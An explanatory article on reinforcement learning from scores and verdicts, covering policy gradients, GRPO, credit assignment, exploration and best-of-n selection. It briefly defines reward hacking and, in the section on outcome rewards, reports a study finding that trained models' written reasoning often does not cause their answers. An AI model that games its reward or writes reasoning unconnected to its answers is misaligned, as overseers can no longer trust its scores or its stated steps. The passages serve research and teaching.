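# Learning from evaluative feedback alone, without demonstrations or a known solution

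## What it means to learn from judgements alone

Learning from evaluative feedback means improving from judgements of one's own attempts. The learner tries something, gets a score or a verdict, and becomes more likely to repeat what went well. Nobody shows it how to do the task. Animals learn this way when food follows a successful action. Computer scientists call the machine version reinforcement learning and have worked on it since the 1950s. It is now a major stage in training language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents.

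The approach is most useful where people can recognise good work but can't produce it. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, give master-level chess and the control of a national power grid as examples, because few people, if any, can do either well, but people can score an attempt. How much a learner can learn from such scores depends on the kind of information they provide.

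### Evaluation and instruction

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) distinguish evaluative feedback from instructive feedback. Evaluative feedback indicates how good the action taken was, so it depends entirely on that action. Instructive feedback indicates the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Suppose a learner has to press one of 100 buttons and presses number 12. A judge who answers "six points" gives evaluative feedback. The learner cannot tell whether six is the best or worst possible score without pressing other buttons. A teacher who answers "it should have been number 80" gives instructive feedback, and would have given the same answer after any other press.

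Learning from evaluative feedback requires exploration, which means trying actions other than those that currently look best. In Barto and Dietterich's example, a person with poor phone reception walks around watching the signal bars. Each reading measures the signal at the current spot but doesn't show which way to walk or how strong the signal is at the best spot. The person wants the location x* where the signal R(x) is highest. The shortfall at any location x is R(x*) − R(x), which the person can't calculate without already knowing x*. A spot is better only in comparison with another, so the person has to try worse spots too.

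A verdict can carry much less information than the answer itself. If each of the 100 buttons is equally likely to be the single right one, a learner who is told its number gains log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A learner who is told only "right" or "wrong" after one press gains about 0.08 bits on average. With two buttons and a reliable verdict, both learners gain the same amount, because "wrong" for one button means "right" for the other. This is no longer true when the outcome of a press depends partly on chance. If the two buttons succeed on 10% and 20% of presses, a learner who takes every failure as evidence for the other button will keep switching and never settle on the better one.

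### The parts of the arrangement

In the early 1960s Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that played noughts and crosses. It is a simple example that shows most of the parts of learning from judgements alone. Each box stood for one position in the game and each colour for one possible move. To move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used if the machine had won, or removed beads from them if it had lost.

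In MENACE, the learner is the set of boxes. Its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, is the mix of beads in each box. If a box holds three red beads and one blue, the red move is three times as likely as the blue one. The judge is whoever or whatever evaluates the attempts, here a person who checks the board to see who won. The reward is the number attached to an attempt, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. MENACE had no demonstrations, which would have been an expert's games for it to imitate.

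In work on language models, a base model is one that has only learned to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", it will probably continue with "Paris". A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a script that runs a sorting program on test lists and checks that the output is in order. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses a verifier as the judge. For example, the model writes several answers to an arithmetic problem, the verifier accepts those that end in the right number, and training makes answers like them more probable.

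### Three conditions that people run together

Learning "without a teacher" can mean that the learner gets no demonstrations, that the judge cannot perform the task, or that nobody has a solution. In practice, these conditions do not always occur together.

| Case | Does the learner get demonstrations? | Could the judge do the task? | Does anybody have a solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A piano teacher who can play the piece says only "better" or "worse" | No | Yes | Yes |
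| A coach corrects an athlete who also studies recordings of champions | Yes | No | Yes |
| A mathematician sets a new puzzle, which she could solve but has not, to a student who has seen similar ones solved | Only of similar puzzles | Yes | No |
| A controller learns to balance a pole from a signal that the pole has fallen | No | No | Yes |
| A network learns to move a simulated arm from a score for each reach | No | No | No |

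The coach comes from Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, who point out that a coach's comments help a professional athlete whose performance the coach could not match. (The recordings are an addition, to keep the first two conditions apart.)

Pole balancing shows that the absence of demonstrations can be a choice. In this task, a controller moves a cart to keep a pole hinged to it upright. As Sutton and Barto recount, Widrow and Smith trained a controller in 1964 with instruction from a teacher already able to balance the pole. In 1968, Michie and Chambers gave their controller only a failure signal, when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track, even though a solution already existed. In Go, too, there were plenty of human expert moves to copy. Zhang and colleagues report that a program which learned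 the game from scratch could outplay an earlier one that had begun by imitating those moves.

All three conditions hold in the arm experiment. *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control* (Barto, 2003) describes a neural network that receives the starting position of a hand and a target position, and has to produce six numbers that shape the forces on the arm's joints. Nobody knew which six numbers would work for a given pair of positions, so there were no examples to train on. The distance by which the hand missed did not show which of the six numbers to change. But scoring a movement was easy. The score was 1 if the hand reached the target and stopped there, and lower the further away it ended up or the faster it shot past. After a few thousand movements, the network could reach with reasonable accuracy, including between positions it had not practised.

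The third condition partly depends on the first, because nobody can demonstrate a solution that nobody has. But the learner may have seen many similar problems solved, as the student in the table has, and the judge may be able to solve this one in an afternoon. Whether a task counts as "unsolved" or "never demonstrated" therefore depends on whether one means the single problem or that kind of problem.

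Under the second condition, the judge does not know the right answer but can still evaluate an attempt. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a film critic, who may mark a film down out of general dissatisfaction without a concrete idea of a better one. The judge need not observe the actions either. For example, one can evaluate a person's movements without knowing anything about the nerve signals that produced them.

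### Hard cases for the definitions

Sutton and Barto define evaluation and instruction in their pure forms, but much real feedback mixes the two. To sort it, it helps to ask whether the feedback would have been the same if the learner had acted differently, and whether it identifies a better action. Both answers are no for pure evaluation and yes for pure instruction.

Much human judgement reaches language models as a choice between two attempts, and such a choice is a form of evaluation. The verdict only compares those two attempts. It does not identify anything better than the winner, which may still be bad. If an expert wrote one of the attempts and the learner imitates whichever one wins, the learner is receiving a demonstration as well as a comparison.

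When a judge marks an attempt against an answer key, the judge has the correct answer, which is an instruction, but tells the learner only whether the attempt matched it, which is an evaluation. Barto and Dietterich note that any task with known answers can be converted this way, by turning small errors into large rewards, although this makes the task harder and it is not clear why anyone would want to. In general, evaluations cannot be converted into instructions. Developers who use RLVR on problems with known answers do have a reason to use evaluations, because the key usually holds only a final number, so there may be no demonstration of the steps to imitate. This training meets the first condition, at least during the RLVR stage, but it is not evidence that a model can learn what nobody knows, since somebody had to write the key.

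A proof checker is a program that goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. It does not need an answer key or the ability to find a proof, and it works equally well on theorems that nobody has proved, so all three conditions can hold. Its verdict is still evaluative, but unlike a phone's signal bars, the verdict does not depend on comparison with other attempts, so a single accepted proof ends the search. Many verifiers are less exact. A script with a handful of tests will pass some faulty programs, which leaves room for reward hacking, meaning a high score earned in a way that fails the intended task.

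Corrections fall between the two definitions. A user might write to a software agent, "you should have checked the file first". The message specifies a better action, so its content is instructive, but the agent received it only because it had not checked the file. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a training system that separates the evaluation in such messages from the correction. After each action by the agent, a second model reads the response, which may be a user's reply, a test result or an error message. It rates the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. It also decides whether the response contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" and a passing test do not, but an error message that points to a particular line does, even though it locates the fault without supplying the repair. The system condenses a response that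 contains a correction into a hint, runs the agent's model again with the hint added to its prompt, and trains it to favour the resulting word choices without the hint.

Wang and colleagues call this second signal "directive". It gives guidance on every word of an answer, whereas the reward is a single number. However, it is available only on some turns, while every scored turn yields a reward. Standard RLVR can use only the reward.

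Written critiques vary in how much instruction they give. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods by how far they compress a critique, from those that keep its full text to those that reduce it to a single number. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a scheme near the instructive end, in which a judge checks a research proposal against a list of criteria. For each criterion the proposal fails, the judge marks the offending passage, describes the problem and writes a minimal edit to fix it. Each edit names an improvement, but only for that proposal. Many of the comments that ordinary users type to chatbots convey little more than a score. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), these often "signal dissatisfaction but offer little information about specific next steps".

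The critic's knowledge matters more than whether the feedback is in words. *Seq@K* (2026) reports tests of agents that retry a task after feedback on earlier failures. On one benchmark, where a rubric lists the criteria an answer must meet, agents told only that they had failed repaired about as many missed criteria as agents that started afresh without feedback. Critiques from a critic without the rubric did no better, but agents repaired many more when the critic had the rubric. The learner matters too. On coding tasks, pass/fail feedback over five attempts changed the success rate of two weaker models by at most 3.3 percentage points compared with five independent attempts, but it did help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could work out why its code had failed. These agents were retrying tasks, not being trained, so the results are evidence about how much a learner can infer from a judgement,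 but not about the effect of repeated training on judgements.

The last hard case is a learner that has seen solutions before its evaluative training begins. A base model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions to problems like those it will later face. Even if every signal it then receives during RLVR is purely evaluative, it has already seen similar tasks done. Sutton and Barto would not object to calling this reinforcement learning, since they write that the approach "by no means entails a tabula rasa view" of learning and that prior knowledge can be critical for efficiency. But "trained on judgements alone" describes only one stage of the model's training, so its success is weaker evidence of how much can be learned from judgements alone than the success of the Go program that started from scratch.

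### Selection, association and the law of effect

An evaluation does not show the learner a better action, so the learner has to try alternatives and compare the results. Sutton and Barto call this kind of learning selectional. They call learning associative if it ties actions to the situations in which they work. Natural selection is selectional because organisms vary and some leave more offspring, but it is not associative as biologists commonly understand it. Supervised learning is associative but not selectional, because the system learns from examples labelled with the correct answer and does not need to try others.

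Trial and error combines search and memory. The phone user who has found a good spot remembers it and goes straight back for the next call, so later searches become shorter or unnecessary. The trials don't have to be random. According to Barto's 2019 article, they can be very sophisticated guesses, as long as the outcome is not completely known beforehand.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied this combination in cats in the 1890s. He shut them in "puzzle boxes" with food visible outside. In one box, a cat had to press a platform, pull a string and move a bar to open the door. The cats clawed and bit at everything until something worked, and they escaped faster over repeated trials, in one case going from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike (1911) stated the principle in *Animal Intelligence* as the law of effect, which holds that responses closely followed by satisfaction become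 more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur in it, while discomfort weakens the connection. He later modified the law, partly because reward and punishment had different effects, and learning theorists continue to dispute its details. Sutton and Barto still treat it as a basic principle behind much behaviour.

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" that would fill gaps in its instructions with random choices, cancel them on a pain signal and make them permanent on a pleasure signal. Barto argues that much of the work that followed studied error correction instead, because researchers confused it with trial and error. Error correction requires the correct output, against which the error is measured. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, for example, described their 1960 learning rule as trial and error, although it corrected errors against known answers.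 Widrow later worked on learning from evaluation. *Punish/Reward* (Widrow, Gupta and Maitra, 1973) describes a program that learned blackjack from wins and losses, and calls the method "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher. Sutton and Barto took the word "critic" from that paper, and reinforcement learning researchers still use it for the part of a system that evaluates actions without supplying the right ones.

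## How a score changes what the learner does

The learner needs a rule for turning a score into a change in behaviour, because the score doesn't show which action would have been better. The blackjack program of 1973 used one of the simplest rules. After a win, it learned from the decisions it had made as if a teacher had given them as the correct answers, and after a loss it did the same with the opposite decisions.

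### Wins and losses as made-up answers

Widrow and colleagues could do this because their program was an adaptive threshold element, which has only two outputs. It gives one output if the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold and the other if it does not. In blackjack, the two outputs can stand for taking another card and stopping. The usual way to train such a unit is to show it inputs labelled with the right output and adjust the weights to move its output towards each label. Widrow and colleagues kept this procedure but took the labels from the result of the game. The program started with no knowledge of the game or its aim, and its play came close to the optimal strategy worked out by the mathematician Edward Thorp.

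Many of those labels must have been wrong, because even perfect play loses many hands, and after each of those losses the program learned the opposite of a good decision. The rule still works if wrong labels are a minority, but it does badly when even the best action usually fails. With the earlier pair of buttons, which succeed on 10% and 20% of presses, a learner that moves its probabilities a small fixed fraction of the way towards each label ends up pressing the better one only about 53% of the time. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) discusses a rule that multiplies the adjustment after a failure by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0, the learner changes only after successes.

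With more than two actions, the trick fails for a different reason. The opposite of "take a card" is "stop", but pressing button 12 out of 100 has no single opposite, because the learner could press any of the other 99. Beygelzimer and Langford (2008) worked out how much performance can be lost by converting such a problem into right-or-wrong classification when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. With k actions, the learner's shortfall from the best possible result can be up to k − 1 times the classifier's own shortfall, a factor of 1 for two actions and 99 for 100. No conversion of this kind can guarantee a smaller factor.

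### From a score to a direction of change

A rule that works for any number of actions comes from asking how the average score depends on the policy. Let θ stand for the learner's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Let π(a) be the probability that the learner picks action a, and q(a) the average score that action a receives. The learner's average score is then

J = Σ π(a) q(a),

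where the sum runs over all actions. To improve, the learner should change θ in the direction in which J rises fastest. This direction is the gradient of J, written ∇J. The learner can estimate it in three steps:

1. Only the probabilities depend on θ, not the scores, so ∇J = Σ q(a) ∇π(a). The learner can't compute this sum, because it doesn't know q(a) and can try only one action at a time.
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(a) changes nothing, so ∇J = Σ π(a) · [q(a) ∇π(a) / π(a)]. Each term now has the probability of its action as its weight. The sum is therefore the average of the bracket over the actions that the learner actually picks.
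3. A single attempt gives one sample of that average. If the learner picks action A and receives the score R, then R ∇π(A) / π(A) equals ∇J on average. Since ∇π / π is the same as ∇ ln π, the update is θ ← θ + α R ∇ ln π(A), where α is a small step size.

Williams named rules of this form REINFORCE and proved that the average update never points in a direction that lowers the expected score, though a single update may.

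The term ∇ ln π(A) is the direction that makes the learner more likely to repeat the action it just took, and the score determines how far the learner moves in that direction. Dividing by π(A) corrects for how often the learner picks each action. A learner that picks one action 90% of the time and another 10% gets nine times as many chances to reinforce the first. Sutton and Barto note that without the division, the learner might come to favor the frequent action even if it did not earn the higher score.

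The learner does not need to know how the judge arrives at the score. It differentiates only its own policy, which it knows, and the score R enters the formula as a number. That number could come from a person's opinion, a program's test results or how long a pole stayed up. Williams describes the expected score as a function of the learner's weights that is definite but unknown to the learner. The update still favors actions that score higher, even if the score measures the wrong thing.

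If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the learner changes nothing after a failure. After a success, it adjusts exactly as it would if a teacher had demonstrated that attempt. This is the first half of the blackjack rule. Some developers apply it literally by keeping a model's successful attempts and retraining the model on them.

### Subtracting a baseline

The plain rule has a practical weakness when all scores are positive, because it makes every attempt more likely, including the poor ones. Suppose a learner presses two buttons equally often, and the first always gives 10 points while the second always gives 11. Let θ be the strength of its preference for the second button, so that ∇ ln π(A) is −½ after pressing the first and +½ after pressing the second. Pressing the first button changes θ by −5α, and pressing the second changes it by +5.5α. The average change is +0.25α, which is in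 the right direction, but half of the updates go the wrong way and are twenty times as large as the average.

Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from every score gives the first button an adjusted score of −0.5 and the second +0.5. Pressing either button now changes θ by +0.25α, which makes the higher-scoring second button more likely to be pressed. The average update is the same as before.

The average stays the same for any baseline b that does not depend on the chosen action. Subtracting b from the scores changes the gradient by

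Σ b ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total, and a constant multiplied by these changes cancels out. Sutton and Barto point out that even a baseline of 1,000 would leave the expected update unchanged. But it would make learning slow because single updates would be huge. They usually use the average of past rewards, which works well in practice. In their tests on ten-action problems with average payoffs near +4, learning was much worse without this baseline.

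### Comparing attempts with each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way of applying these ideas to language models. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If attempt i scores Rᵢ, the group average is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the attempt's "advantage" is

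Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ.

The advantage replaces R in the update. With eight attempts and two successes, μ is 2/8 = 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two successful texts more likely and the six failed ones less likely. Some versions, such as the one in *ThinkPrior* (2026), use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which makes the values about +1.62 and −0.54.

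Because the group average includes the attempt's own score, it is not strictly independent of the chosen action. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless, because subtracting the group average gives the same result as subtracting the average of the other attempts, scaled down by a constant (7/8 for a group of eight). They also show that, with pass/fail scores, the update moves the model from its failed attempts towards its successful ones, and σ is exactly the factor that sets the size of the update.

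| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Size factor σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average. The formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The model learns nothing from the problem, though any separate penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour can still change it. The same happens if all eight succeed, but then the model has less left to learn.

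Scoring failures as −1 and removing the baseline would not help much, because the difficulty with the hundred buttons would remain. The update would make those eight texts less likely and shift their probability to all the others, mostly to those the model was already likely to write. On a problem the model nearly always gets wrong, most of those are wrong too.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, G attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% when p is 50%, 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to a model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Larger groups help, but a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69 attempts to reach 95% of the average update that unlimited attempts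 would give, compared with 11 for a problem with a 50% success rate.

A real training run may have failed for this reason. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to make models safer with GRPO. Training on 30 prompts had no effect, but training on 1,000 did. A larger set would contain more prompts with mixed results, but the paper does not report how many groups were unanimous, so this explanation is untested.

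Several methods avoid training on unanimous groups. DAPO discards them and samples other problems instead. GRESO predicts which problems will be uninformative and skips them, according to the overview in *EP-GRPO* (2026). *ThinkPrior* chooses problems by the probability that a group will contain both successes and failures. These methods save computation, but they do so by moving training to problems the model already solves some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also suggests scores with more than two values. If eight faulty programs pass from two to five of ten tests, their scores differ, so the model can learn from them before it has written one that works.

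Dividing by σ gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this step out. Bay and Yearick calculated that, on the same mathematics problems, the division raises the share of the training signal that goes to the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO made progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled, though neither method can learn from a group with no successes.

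### How much information a mark carries

Unanimous failure is an extreme case of a general limit. If the learner succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail mark carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is highest at p = ½, where it is exactly 1 bit. At p = 1%, it falls to about 0.08 bits, as with the hundred buttons, so eight marks together carry about 0.65 bits. Marks on a finer scale can carry more, up to about 3.5 bits for a whole number from 0 to 10.

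A demonstration can carry far more information than a score. If the learner assigned a solution probability P before seeing it, the solution carries log₂(1/P) bits. A 200-word worked solution carries roughly 200 bits if the learner gave each word a probability of about one half on average. Much of this information is about wording rather than method, but the part that matters may be one unexpected step, which a demonstration supplies even if the learner would almost never have tried it.

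With evaluative feedback, the learner has to produce each step itself. A mark of "correct" on a 200-word attempt carries few bits, yet the update makes all 200 words more likely, because the judge only selects words the learner has already produced. Evaluative training can therefore work with little information per attempt when the learner is already fairly good, but it is very slow when the learner rarely succeeds.

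*EmoGavel* (2026), a method for training models on preferences about emotion, illustrates the difference between learning from scores and learning from demonstrations within GRPO. When all attempts in a group are wrong, the method adds the correct answer as an extra attempt. The correct answer gets a positive advantage and the failed attempts get negative ones, so the model can still learn from the group. The added answer is a demonstration, so the method only works if somebody already has the answer.

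### Credit for individual steps

So far each attempt has counted as one action, but a game or a written solution consists of many decisions. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the credit assignment problem, which is how to divide the credit for a success among all the decisions that may have contributed to it.

The simplest way to assign credit is to give every decision the same amount. The blackjack program rewarded all the decisions in a winning game. Williams extended REINFORCE to sequences with a single reward at the end by adding up the directions ∇ ln π for all the steps and multiplying the total by the reward. GRPO does the same with tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If a solution contains a mistake, a correction and the right final answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with the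 rest.

Over many attempts, this evens out. A step that makes success less likely appears more often in failures than in successes, so on average its probability falls. A step that has no effect on the result gets an average push of zero, for the same reason a baseline adds zero on average. But the averaging takes time. If only one of 100 decisions affected the outcome, the learner still adjusts the other 99 after each attempt, and those adjustments are noise.

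A learner can divide the credit better if it also learns to predict how well things are going. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning as 50% before it moves, and as 60%, 30%, 90% and 100% after each of its first four moves. Instead of crediting all four moves for the win, it can credit each with the change in the estimate, which gives +10, −30, +60 and +10 points. The second move now counts as a mistake although the program won. Methods that use changes in prediction to update a policy are called actor–critic methods. Sutton and Barto explain that these methods reduce noise and often learn faster, but that errors in the predictions become errors in the credit. GRPO uses the group average instead of training a predictor, so it can't tell good steps from bad ones in this way.

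Some newer methods extract a signal for each token from the same pass/fail marks. In one, a copy of the model sees one of the model's own successful solutions and then reads a fresh attempt at the problem. At each token, training moves the model towards what the copy would have written next. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, compared this method with GRPO on four science subjects and a tool-use task, using Qwen3-8B. After one hour of training, the token-by-token method was ahead on four of the five. In chemistry, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 66.4% in that hour, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. After ten hours, the token-by-token method was ahead only in chemistry and physics.

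This method also needs at least one success to show to the copy. Shi and colleagues avoided this by showing the model the correct final answer, asking it to reason towards that answer, and using the reasoning that reached it. In chemistry, their version reached 73.8% after one hour and 82.9% after ten, compared with 73.9% for GRPO after ten hours. In biology, the difference after ten hours was under one point. Like *EmoGavel*, their version depends on an answer key, but the key only needs to contain final answers.

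### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

Another way to assign credit is to have the judge score each step, as OpenClaw-RL does with an agent's actions. Feedback then arrives sooner, and an attempt that fails at the last step can still receive some reward for the earlier steps.

Rewarding each step requires the judge to recognise a good step, which may be harder than recognising a good result. A judge that expects a particular method will mark down an unfamiliar one that works. Step rewards can also draw the learner away from the goal. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. An outcome reward lets the learner use any method, which suits tasks that nobody knows how to do, but it gives the learner no reason to reach the answer by steps that others could follow.

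In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning that models write under outcome rewards contributes to their answers. They used RLVR to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzles and exercises that it could already do some of the time, including geometry and matrix manipulation. A program scored only the final answer, and the researchers measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

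The first measure was causal importance. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A value close to zero means that cutting the reasoning short made hardly any difference, so the model did not need it to reach its answer. The second measure was sufficiency. They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the other model gave the same answer both times.

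Accuracy improved with training, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In the matrix task, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to vague plans that left out the intermediate matrices. In geometry, it wrote out concrete calculations, and causal importance and sufficiency both rose. Only tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points showed reliable gains in both measures.

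The researchers then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, models trained to reason were on average about 5 points less accurate than those trained to answer directly, but on the other tasks they were 18 points more accurate. The model therefore relied on its reasoning where reasoning helped. Where reasoning did not help, the outcome reward did not favor writing anything useful before the answer.

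Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train the model before RLVR on demonstrations, which consisted of a stronger model's reasoning without the final answers. They tested this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. Without demonstrations, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 demonstrations, causal importance reached about 0.4, and with the larger sets, accuracy ended between roughly 50% and 63%. The second was to add one of the two measures to the reward, which improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy and needed no demonstrations. It did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do, because a reward for clear reasoning contains no information about how to solve the task.

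The models were small, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and they could learn to answer many of the puzzles without working anything out, so the results do not show that larger models ignore their reasoning on hard problems. Still, the results show that a rising score for answers is not evidence that the written steps produced them.

### Why the learner has to explore

The learner gets information only about the actions it tries. The policy gradient reflects this limit, because each action's contribution to the average update is multiplied by its probability π(a). An action with probability zero never receives a score, however good it is.

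Sutton and Barto measured how much reward a learner loses by exploring too little. They generated 2,000 problems with ten actions each, in which each action's reward varied randomly around a fixed average. One learner always chose the action with the best average reward so far. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems and received a reward of about 1 point per step, when 1.55 was possible. In the other problems, the best action gave low rewards on its first tries and the learner never went back to it. Another learner chose at random on 10% of its steps. It received more reward in the long run, although its random choices kept it from picking the best action more than 91% of the time.

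A learner that updates only after successes can still settle permanently on the worse action. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?*, proved that this can happen to a simple learner with two actions if its step size stays constant or shrinks too slowly. A lucky early run can make the worse action so probable that the learner practically stops trying the other.

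Williams mentions systematic search as an alternative to random exploration. Another is to start with estimates that are far too high and always choose the action that looks best. Whatever the learner tries first then turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to the next action, and it settles down only when its estimates have become realistic.

Language models usually explore by chance, because they draw each token at random from the probabilities they have learned. Their attempts are therefore concentrated on outputs that are already probable, and training on rewards concentrates them further. *What Broke & Why* warns that the range of problems with mixed results shrinks as a model improves, and recommends tracking the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same result, starting from the first step of training. Some problems are so hard that the model almost never solves them.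 If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the first success will take about 125,000 groups of eight on average. For that reason, researchers still debate whether such training gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

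## Learning by selecting whole behaviours

Selection means keeping or discarding whole attempts without scoring their parts. It uses judgements more crudely than dividing credit among an attempt's steps, because it preserves the faults in winning attempts and loses any good ideas in losing ones.

Selection repeats three steps. Variation produces different attempts, judgement compares or filters them, and retention determines what carries over. In nature, mutation supplies much of the variation, survival and reproduction replace judgement, and genes carry the result to the next generation. The methods in this table differ most in what they retain.

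| Method | Where variation comes from | What the judge does | What the method retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | A model makes n attempts | Picks the best | One attempt, while the model stays the same |
| Expert iteration | A model makes many attempts | Accepts or rejects each | A model retrained on the accepted attempts |
| Genetic algorithm | Random changes and recombination | Scores or ranks candidates | A population of candidates |
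| Evolution strategy | Random shifts around a central candidate | Scores or ranks candidates | The new centre |
| Program search | A language model rewrites programs | Runs and scores each program | A database of programs |
| Shaping | An animal's behaviour varies by itself | Rewards what comes closest to the goal | The animal's changed habits |
| Interactive evolution | Random changes to a design | Picks favourites | The chosen designs |

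### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a model attempts a problem n times and the judge picks the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of finding a solution is 1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56% with 16 attempts and reaches 95% with 59. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the judge always recognises a success.

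Selection also shifts the output away from what the model would normally write. Developers measure this shift because a large one can mean that the model has lost abilities. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, they divide each selected answer's probability under selection by its probability under the original model, take the logarithm of the result, and average over the selected answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

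For best-of-n, this average has a simple form if no two attempts tie. Let u be an attempt's percentile among everything the model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single attempt is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range, so its density is 1. All n attempts fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

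For n = 16, it comes to 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.8 nats.

Many researchers used this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The true value can be much lower when attempts tie, as they do under pass/fail marking. In the example with p = 5% and n = 16, a success comes out 56% of the time instead of 5%, and the true divergence is

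0.56 ln(0.56/0.05) + 0.44 ln(0.44/0.95) ≈ 1.0 nat.

With more attempts, the bound grows without limit, but the true value levels off at ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats, because selection here can at most remove every failure.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the selected attempt beats a fresh one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16, because a fresh attempt has a 1 in 17 chance of being the best of all 17. Best-of-n does not change the model, so the next problem takes another 16 attempts.

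### Retraining on accepted attempts

Expert iteration makes the improvement last by training the model to imitate those of its own attempts that the judge accepted, which serve as the "expert". The retrained model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, describes a well-known version for language models:

1. Show the model a few examples of written reasoning and have it attempt many problems.
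2. Keep the attempts whose final answer matches the answer key.
3. For each failed problem, show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
4. Train the model on the reasoning from both sources, then start again.

The third step uses the answer key as an instruction. Without it, STaR's retraining is closely related to REINFORCE, the rule that multiplies each attempt's direction of change by its score. Let R(y) be 1 if the judge accepts attempt y and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of attempts accepted. Following the objective written out in *Generative Reward Models* (2024), retraining raises the average log-probability of the accepted attempts:

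L(θ) = (1/p) Σ π_old(y) R(y) ln π_θ(y).

The old policy π_old produced the attempts, so it stays fixed while θ changes. The gradient of L is therefore

∇L = (1/p) Σ π_old(y) R(y) ∇ ln π_θ(y).

Before the first update, π_θ and π_old are the same policy. The sum is then the average of R ∇ ln π over the model's own attempts, which is ∇J, the direction that REINFORCE follows on average. So ∇L = ∇J/p, and the first update has the same direction as REINFORCE's average update but is 1/p times as long, or 20 times as long for a problem with a 5% success rate. This also holds for a set of problems if the developer pools all the accepted attempts. Keeping an equal number of accepted attempts per problem gives the hard problems more weight.

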